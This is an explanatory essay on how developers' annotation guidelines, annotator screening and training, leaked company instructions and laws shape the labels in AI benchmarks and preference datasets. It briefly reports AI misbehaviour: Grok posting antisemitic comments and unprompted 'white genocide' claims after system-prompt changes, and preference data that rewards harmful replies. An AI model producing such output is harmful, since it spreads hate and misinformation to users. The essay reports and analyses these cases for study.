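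Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some factual and some about which of several replies is best. Using a method from educational testing, they estimated the general ability of 114 models from the models' answers. They then flagged each item for which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer.

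The language model GPT-5.4, which combined the verdicts of several strong models, judged that 81 per cent of the 874 flagged items were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. There were far more unflagged items, so these figures imply that about four in ten of the faulty items were not flagged. The method flags items on which strong models reject the official answer, so the 81 per cent partly measures how far strong models agree with one another.

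Land and Bikel also read flagged items themselves and traced the errors to their sources. The most common source was a rule the developers had used to create the labels. In one benchmark, the developers inserted a flaw into one of two replies and marked the other as better. They also varied the style, so a very short reply without the flaw was sometimes labelled better than a detailed, more useful reply with it. Other errors came from older datasets that developers had copied without checking. This audit did find developer bias, because Land and Bikel investigated why the labels were wrong as well as counting them.

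The method would still miss a developer's assumption that the models have also learned. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, since these items cannot distinguish strong models from weak ones. The models matched the official answer on most of them. If models have learned the slur rule from public datasets, their answers will all match benchmark labels that follow it.

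Language models can also be poor at detecting particular kinds of error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, AI judges missed almost all the errors a human annotator found in one dataset. Auditors who rely on such judges therefore need people to check some of the items the judges approve.

### Two audits of the same preference data

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two replies. Anthropic published a well-known dataset of this kind, HH-RLHF, with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two audits of the dataset applied different standards and found different faults.

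Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that contradict those of similar conversations. They measured how seeing a similar labelled conversation first changed the probability that a language model gave to the annotator's choice. They flagged the items with the most extreme results and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the similar conversation that contradicted it most. In the test data, Gemini judged 31.5 per cent of flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen labels.

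The number of errors found depended heavily on the judge. Gemini found 191 wrong labels in the test data. When Song and colleagues added two other language models as judges, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three on only 38. The three models reached the same verdict on 48 per cent of all the pairs they judged. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how strictly the models judge labels. Reversing or deleting the labels that Gemini rejected in the training data improved a retrained model's accuracy on the original test by only half a percentage point.

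Some of the labelling errors were serious, such as a preference for harmful instructions over a safe refusal. But a search for contradictions can find only labels that differ from those on similar conversations. If all annotators had followed the same mistaken instruction, similar conversations would have had similar labels, and the search would have found few of the errors.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) questioned what "harmless" means in the dataset. Annotators had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two. The dataset treats the other reply as the harmless choice. Anthropic had deliberately left harm undefined to obtain varied conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 randomly selected "harmless" replies and judged each on its own.

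Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless because the model failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, and annotators preferred them because the alternative was worse.

Most of these labels may be correct by the instructions, which asked only for a comparison. A second annotator would often have made the same choice, and reversing the label would mark an even worse reply as harmless. The problem is that annotators were given two harmful replies and the one they preferred was treated as harmless. A developer who uses the labels only to rank replies still learns which of two is less harmful, as the annotators intended, but one who also trains a model to imitate the preferred replies, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their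 own experiments, teaches it to copy failures and harmful answers.

Without a definition, annotators also brought very different ideas of harm to the task. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such conversations should not count equally in a safety dataset. Their categories also rest on a judgement, since they expected an acceptable reply to refuse or give a warning. But they published the categories and the reasons for them, so readers can disagree with the standard and still use the counts.

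### What dataset papers report

The second kind of audit examines what papers report about their quality control, rather than the labels themselves. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned people labelling, writing or checking data. They rated the quality management of about 25 per cent of these as excellent, 45 per cent as sufficient and 30 per cent as "subpar". Papers rated subpar reported no agreement figure, manual inspection, error rate or similar check, and at most combined several annotators' labels. The table shows how often papers with human annotation mentioned particular practices.

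| Practice | Papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| An agreement figure | 52% |
| A separate step to validate labels | 41% |
| A pilot study | 22% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| An estimated error rate | 18% |
| Refining the label scheme or guideline | 10% |
| Annotators' feedback on the task | 6% |

The practices most likely to expose a faulty guideline are at the bottom of the table. The agreement figures at the top were often hard to use. About half of the papers that reported agreement did not interpret the figure, and some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Others used Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, for larger groups. When developers measured agreement on only part of the data, about half of the figures were based on 200 items or fewer.

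Estimated error rates had similar problems. The median was 6 per cent, but developers usually checked small samples, with a median of 200 items, and none gave a statistical reason for the sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but if the checkers use the developer's guideline, the estimate still measures how well annotators followed that guideline.

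A single researcher rated the papers, going through them several times. Klie and colleagues explain that they used one rater because the work needed expertise and took more than 100 hours, but nobody tested whether a second person would have rated the same 30 per cent subpar. They took their sample from a website that favours popular datasets, and suspect that quality control is generally worse than their results suggest.

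Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered more papers by having a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract up to 26 details about each annotation task. They searched major language-technology conferences and journals from 2018 to 2025 and collected records of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers usually stated how the researchers had recruited annotators (90.4 per cent of tasks) and what expertise the annotators had (86.5 per cent), but they mentioned training for only 18.7 per cent and released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent.

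To test the extraction, the researchers labelled 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. Gemini matched their answers 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2 per cent). However, the test left out 20 of the 61 papers first chosen, because people could not agree on how many tasks they contained or found them too complex. People also agreed less often on whether guidelines were available and on what quality control had taken place. The figure for guidelines is therefore less precise than it looks. The figure for training is more convincing, because Klie and colleagues found almost the same figure by a different method.

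Other fields have similar gaps. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, checked all 956 articles that four leading psychology journals published in 2020 and 2021. In 200 of them, people had sorted material such as interviews or videos into categories. Of these 200 articles, 79 per cent gave an agreement figure, but only 36 per cent included a coding manual, the equivalent of a guideline, and only 23 per cent had one with enough detail. Most of the 200 articles therefore reported how well the coders agreed without adequately explaining the rules they used.

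Agreement figures can also mislead when researchers do not report how they obtained them. In simulations, Conry-Murray and colleagues found that testing agreement repeatedly or adding a category for missing data can inflate kappa. They call this "kappa-hacking".

### Whether checklists help

One remedy is to require authors to answer standard questions. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist on data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of relevant details in each task's description and compared the trend before and after that year. The share had been rising steadily since 2018. It rose slightly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before, and they found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist.

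The study found that reporting levelled off at about the same time for papers that create datasets and papers that use annotators to evaluate models' outputs. The slowdown therefore does not seem to come from the growth in evaluation work, which researchers describe less fully. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because a major machine-learning conference had introduced a similar one in 2021. Without a comparable group of papers that had no checklist, the study cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

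Researchers have also proposed templates for describing datasets, such as "datasheets" and "data statements". According to Klie and colleagues, these mostly cover the data's origin, intended use and possible bias, along with the annotators' background, and none that they found focuses on quality management as a whole. To help an auditor look for developer bias, a completed template would have to include the full guideline, its earlier versions and the annotators' objections. It could also record who made the main decisions, as Miceli and colleagues proposed.

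### Comparing safeguards with bias

Annotators may have been trained even if a paper does not mention it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat missing details as a lack of transparency, not as evidence about what happened. Klie and colleagues assume that many more annotators received training and feedback than the papers report, especially those who worked under contract. A reported safeguard may also have been weak, since even a short introduction can count as training.

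A well-documented process does not guarantee good labels either. TACRED's developers had crowdworkers validate a quarter of the annotations, measured agreement, and estimated an error rate from a random sample. Audits of reporting look for such practices, but these checks did not prevent the restricted lists of relations from excluding some correct answers.

None of the audits described here compares a dataset's safeguards with the amount of developer bias in its labels. The audits of labels mostly examine one dataset at a time or do not record how each developer trained and checked its annotators, while the audits of reporting record these safeguards but do not relabel the data.

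Researchers could combine the two kinds of audit by selecting, say, 20 datasets of abusive comments and asking each developer about training, calibration sessions, double-labelling and review. People who had not read the guidelines would then judge 500 random comments from each dataset by the dataset's stated purpose, and separate annotators would judge the same comments by the original guidelines. If a label followed the guidelines but conflicted with the purpose, the researchers could attribute the error to the developer rather than the annotators. They could then check whether such errors were less common in datasets with particular safeguards.

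The result would show only a correlation, because developers who spend more on training may also write better guidelines. It would also depend on developers remembering and disclosing what they did. Many developers could not supply a guideline, so the researchers could count the errors in those datasets but could not tell who had made them.

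## Developers' documents, press reports and legal rules

Most dataset papers include no information about how the developer trained its annotators, but a few developers of language models have described their training procedures in detail. Journalists have also obtained instructions that companies kept private, and some governments now regulate annotation. These sources can show who decided which labels were correct and how annotators learned this. They are much weaker evidence of what annotators did or how the training changed the labels.

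### Agreement with the developer as a hiring test

OpenAI described an early and influential training procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. Annotators then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. An assumption shared by the annotators could therefore affect answers to prompts that none of them had seen.

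About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI found them through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective, but the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6.

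Three of the four parts thus measured how well candidates met the researchers' own standard. Like gold items, such a test removes careless people but also people who consistently disagree with the standard. Because a hiring test removes them before the project starts, even a complete record of every annotator's labels will not include the rejected candidates' disagreements.

The fourth part could bring in knowledge that the researchers lacked. They wanted a team sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. However, this part relied on candidates' opinions of themselves, and they still had to do well on the other three parts.

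The threshold was also high compared with the researchers' own consistency. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, but a candidate with 75 per cent agreement may have matched the researchers about as well as they matched each other. Some candidates may have been rejected over ordinary differences of opinion.

After hiring annotators, OpenAI trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers amended confusing instructions and changed some of the labels they asked for. For instance, they stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group. Close contact with annotators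 can therefore improve a guideline, at least when a flaw in it makes the work difficult.

### What the agreement figures could not reveal

The annotators who had passed the test agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken it, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. These figures don't support the idea that selecting people for agreement with the researchers makes them agree more with each other. However, this was not an experiment on screening, and any difference in the answers the two groups ranked could explain the gap.

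The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the first did. In another check, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's preferences with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. Both results are good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular annotators. They are much less informative about developer bias, since all five groups had passed the same test and received the same training, and the second group presumably followed OpenAI's instructions too.

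None of these checks could detect a mismatch in the instructions. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Annotators who followed the first instructions perfectly would therefore sometimes have preferred an answer that the researchers considered worse. The researchers disclosed the mismatch and explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first during training required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. Without that disclosure, high agreement between annotators would have made the rankings look sound.

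The evaluation instructions also told annotators to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That standard is reasonable for a commercial product, but a novelist or historian might prefer a different answer.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mainly the annotators and themselves, rather than to human values in general. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. OpenAI had selected all of these people partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the mix of nationalities may not reflect a wide range of views.

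Later overviews treat this kind of screening as normal practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts and agreement among annotators as the two standard criteria for selecting annotators. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes choosing annotators with high agreement to be "super raters". *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay, instead remarks that the people who give the model feedback also need "reinforcing", through training and detailed instructions.

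The case for screening is strongest where the experts' knowledge does not depend on the project. A radiologist who finds a fracture knows something that an untrained annotator does not. OpenAI's researchers knew how they wanted sensitive speech labelled, but a candidate from a group that the speech concerned might have understood it better.

### Rechecking and group training at Nvidia

The chip company Nvidia went further in correcting annotators while they worked. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents 34,248 prompts and conversations for training models that block unsafe content. The team averaged twelve annotators, all living in the United States. At least three people labelled each item that went to annotators, choosing from categories such as violence, harassment and profanity.

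Two or three times a week, the project leads rechecked at least 15, and often 20 to 30, randomly chosen items out of every 100 that three annotators had completed. (Elsewhere in the paper, the audited share is 10 to 15 per cent.) The leads sent each annotator the corrections, with brief explanations based on the guideline. Between batches, annotators had at least one full working day to correct their own labels. They could search for keywords, consult a regularly updated list of questions and examples, or reread items at random. Every two weeks, or as needed, the leads held compulsory group training on common discrepancies.

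An example shows how these steps work together. Suppose a batch of 3,000 items includes 60 dark jokes about violence, and the guideline does not mention jokes. One annotator marks them as violence, another as safe, and a third as needing caution. A lead who rechecks 15 per cent of the batch will see about nine of the jokes. She decides they are safe, corrects the annotators who disagreed, and points them to the guideline's line on judging words in context.

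On the correction day, the annotators search for similar jokes and relabel the other 51. At the next group session, the lead presents one joke as an example, and the rest of the team adopts her reading. The joke then goes into the list of questions, so annotators mark similar jokes as safe from the start of the next batch.

The lead considered nine jokes, and her decision settled the labels for all 60 and for many later ones. As with the trainer's rule on sarcasm, the labels improve only if the lead's interpretation is right. If ten of the 60 are real threats phrased as jokes, the procedure has replaced some correct labels with wrong ones and removed the disagreement that might have led someone to look again.

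Unlike ordinary adjudication, Nvidia's procedure lets the leads see items on which all three annotators agreed, because they sample at random. They may therefore notice that everyone has misread a rule. They are less likely to notice that a rule is wrong, since they use the guideline to explain their corrections. The recheck also catches only some accidental mistakes. If 150 of the 3,000 items contain a slip, a 15 per cent sample will include about 22 of them, and the rest will be fixed only if the annotators correct them themselves.

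Annotators could not see one another's labels, which Ghosh and colleagues consider essential to preventing bias. This stops annotators from copying one another, but the same leads trained them all. Agreement reached about 74 per cent, but this single figure for the whole project cannot show whether the training raised agreement or made the labels more accurate.

Months of such corrections may also make a team's labels harder to reproduce. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Common Law Annotations* that efforts to increase agreement can lead to very specific guidelines, and hypothesise that different groups of annotators may then diverge. Nvidia could test for this by having two new groups label the same items, one with only the original guideline and the other also with the list of questions. If the second group's labels were much closer to the existing ones than the first group's,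 the list would contain rules that the guideline does not.

### How Nvidia used its annotators' doubts

Unlike annotators on the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, Nvidia's annotators could report gaps in the guideline. If an unsafe item fitted no category, they could choose "Other" and describe the danger in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues sorted these descriptions into nine additional categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation.

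The researchers report that the new categories improved their safety model, but the evidence is mixed. On test sets from other developers, the model's average F1 score was 0.803 with the categories and 0.787 without them. After the researchers added training examples of a chatbot refusing unsafe requests, the scores were 0.808 with the categories and 0.813 without them. The categories may still help explain to a user why the system blocked a message.

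The "Other" option is more likely to reveal missing categories than mistaken ones. For instance, profanity was one of the twelve core categories, and items in it counted as unsafe. An annotator who doubted that swearing is unsafe could ask the leads about it, but had no label to record the objection.

Annotators could also mark an ambiguous item as "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues counted these items as safe in all the reported experiments because they wanted a permissive model. Since the dataset keeps the original label, others can see this choice, and a company with a stricter policy can count the items as unsafe instead. Neither would be possible if annotators had been forced to choose between safe and unsafe.

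Ghosh and colleagues separated harassment from hate partly to match Nvidia's "organizational values". Their annotators had judged each conversation as a whole, so the researchers also needed separate labels for the chatbots' replies. For conversations marked unsafe, three language models voted on whether the reply was unsafe too. The researchers chose these models and their prompts by how closely the results matched those of WildGuard, a safety model from another group. WildGuard's standard of harm could therefore influence the labels, and better training for Nvidia's annotators would not have changed that.

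Ghosh and colleagues' discussion of limitations mentions the annotators' personal views and cultural backgrounds, and biases in the language models that voted. It omits the leads' interpretation of the guideline, although the leads' corrections and training sessions gave that interpretation more influence than any single annotator's opinion. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risks may be incomplete.

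### Leaked instructions at Apple

OpenAI and Nvidia chose what to publish about their annotators, but leaks can reveal instructions that a company would rather keep private, including some on political subjects. In 2025, an anonymous source sent a trade publication a 170-page Apple document for people who rate a digital assistant's answers. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, the raters scored answers for qualities such as truthfulness and harmfulness.

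In September 2025, Politico reported that Apple had changed its instructions to AI evaluators after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The report drew on documents from TransPerfect, a subcontractor in Barcelona where about 200 people evaluated Apple's AI. According to MobileSyrup's (2025) summary of the report, the new instructions called for more care on contested subjects such as elections, vaccines, and diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

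Apple and TransPerfect denied that the policy had changed. AppleInsider, which rejects the political interpretation, points out that the companies did not deny updating the guidelines regularly. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* adds that technology companies commonly use subcontractors for this work.

The dates of earlier versions give Apple's explanation some support. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to 23 September 2024 and version 3.2 to 11 November 2024. The leaked version 3.3 was dated 27 January 2025, so the new versions came seven and eleven weeks apart. If the March 2025 version that Politico described belongs to the same series, its timing was not unusual. Particular changes could still have had a political motive, and a company can change what annotators reward without calling it a change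 in policy.

The reports compare the 2024 and 2025 versions of the instructions, but not the labels produced under them. Measuring the effect on the labels would require similar groups of annotators to rate the same answers under each version.

### Political instructions at xAI

Reports about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describe a more openly political aim. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing the news site Business Insider, states that internal reviewers had to challenge the chatbot Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Business Insider also reported that documents for annotators warned against "woke ideology". Musk has publicly accused competitors of political bias and promised that xAI would have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

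If these accounts are accurate, xAI deliberately trained annotators to apply the company's view. Whether that is developer bias depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. If they are supposed to measure whether an answer is one xAI would like Grok to give, annotators who follow the instructions label correctly. If they are supposed to measure truth or political neutrality, the instructions may introduce a systematic error, because they direct annotators' suspicion at one side. xAI could reply that the model already leans the other way and needs correcting. To support this, the company would have to compare the corrected answers with a standard that its own staff did not write.

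Training and quality checks would not protect against such an error, because work would count as good if it followed the instructions, as it did at the annotation companies that Miceli and colleagues observed.

A New York Times test found political changes in Grok's answers, but it did not measure the effect of instructions to annotators. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. A system prompt is a standing instruction a chatbot receives with each user's message. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

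A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but new instructions for annotators affect a model only after the annotators have produced labels and the company has trained the model on those labels. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models on labels collected under each version and test them with the same system prompt.

xAI did make some of its instructions public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts after the chatbot began mentioning "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In July, outsiders could read that a new prompt told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, shortly before it posted antisemitic comments. PolitiFact, which published Czopek's article, asked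 xAI what it was doing about hate speech and received no response. The promise covered system prompts, so it did not give outsiders the same access to annotators' instructions.

### When annotators depart from the procedure

Even a complete set of instructions is not evidence that annotators followed them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and that several lost their jobs because they used AI for the work.

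Annotators who let a chatbot choose the labels may pass on its assumptions instead of applying their training. If two annotators use the same chatbot, double-labelling may show high agreement even though neither judged the items. The dismissals show that the rule against chatbot labelling was enforced at least sometimes, but they don't show how many of these labels remained in the data.

Privacy can make an outside check harder. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) cites leaked internal documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive personal information. A developer cannot simply publish such material for outsiders to relabel, but it could publish the guideline or let independent annotators work on a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

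### What laws and standards require

Legal rules could require developers to have their guidelines examined, but the main ones deal mostly with process. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. Developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation, and must look for certain biases and take measures against them. These practices must also cover developers' assumptions about what the data measure and represent.

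That last requirement comes close to a check on whether the guideline itself is right. If a hiring system's developer labels past employees as "successful" when they stayed for five years, it should consider whether length of service measures success. But Article 10 does not specify training for annotators, separate roles for annotators and reviewers, or spot checks, and it does not require an independent person to examine the guideline. Developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but they must describe their labelling procedures, where relevant, in technical documentation that authorities can ask to see.

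The Act originally set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A filter for abusive comments, like the video company's, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 10 would not cover the slur rule whichever dates apply.

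China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear and workable annotation rules, train their annotators, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. During an inspection, the authorities can also require a developer to explain its annotation rules. Someone outside the company may therefore examine the rules, but that person represents a government with its own requirements for content, and the same measures oblige services to uphold "core socialist values".

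Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, the same person may not both label and review within one task. A reviewer must approve every safety label, but for other labels it is enough to review a sample from each batch. The guideline for safety labels must cover 31 listed risks, including violations of core socialist values. Separating the roles prevents annotators from approving their own mistakes, but annotators and reviewers must both apply the official list. A national standard on data annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, followed in November 2025 and covers annotation tools, rules, staff and checks.

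The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning more generally. Its third part sets requirements for managing data quality, and its fourth gives guidance on organising the labelling of training data. Developers can adopt these standards voluntarily, or a customer can require them in a contract. An assessor could confirm that the video company manages its data in an orderly way without considering whether friendly comments that contain slurs are abusive.

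### Records that would allow an independent check

Researchers have proposed more detailed records than these rules require. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) designed a form that the developer and the annotation provider complete together before work begins. It states the finished system's purpose, who owns the guideline, and how people will learn of changes to it. It also sets out a channel for feedback and the checks to be made, such as a weekly audit of 10 per cent of the labels.

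The statement of purpose is particularly useful for finding developer bias because an outsider can compare each rule with it. The form also lets the annotation provider raise problems before thousands of labels depend on the guideline. But the provider may be as reluctant to question a client as the company in Sofia was. Peng and colleagues evaluated their proposal on a car-industry project and against a list of 18 known types of annotation error. The results suggest that the form covers many familiar problems, but they are not evidence that it leads to better labels.

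Users of a dataset also need to know about decisions that developers make during annotation. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team that lets annotators adjust an image's contrast. This helps them see fine details, but in a noisy image they may mistake background noise for part of an object. If the team documents its decision, users can leave out the noisy images; otherwise, they may trust shapes that do not exist.
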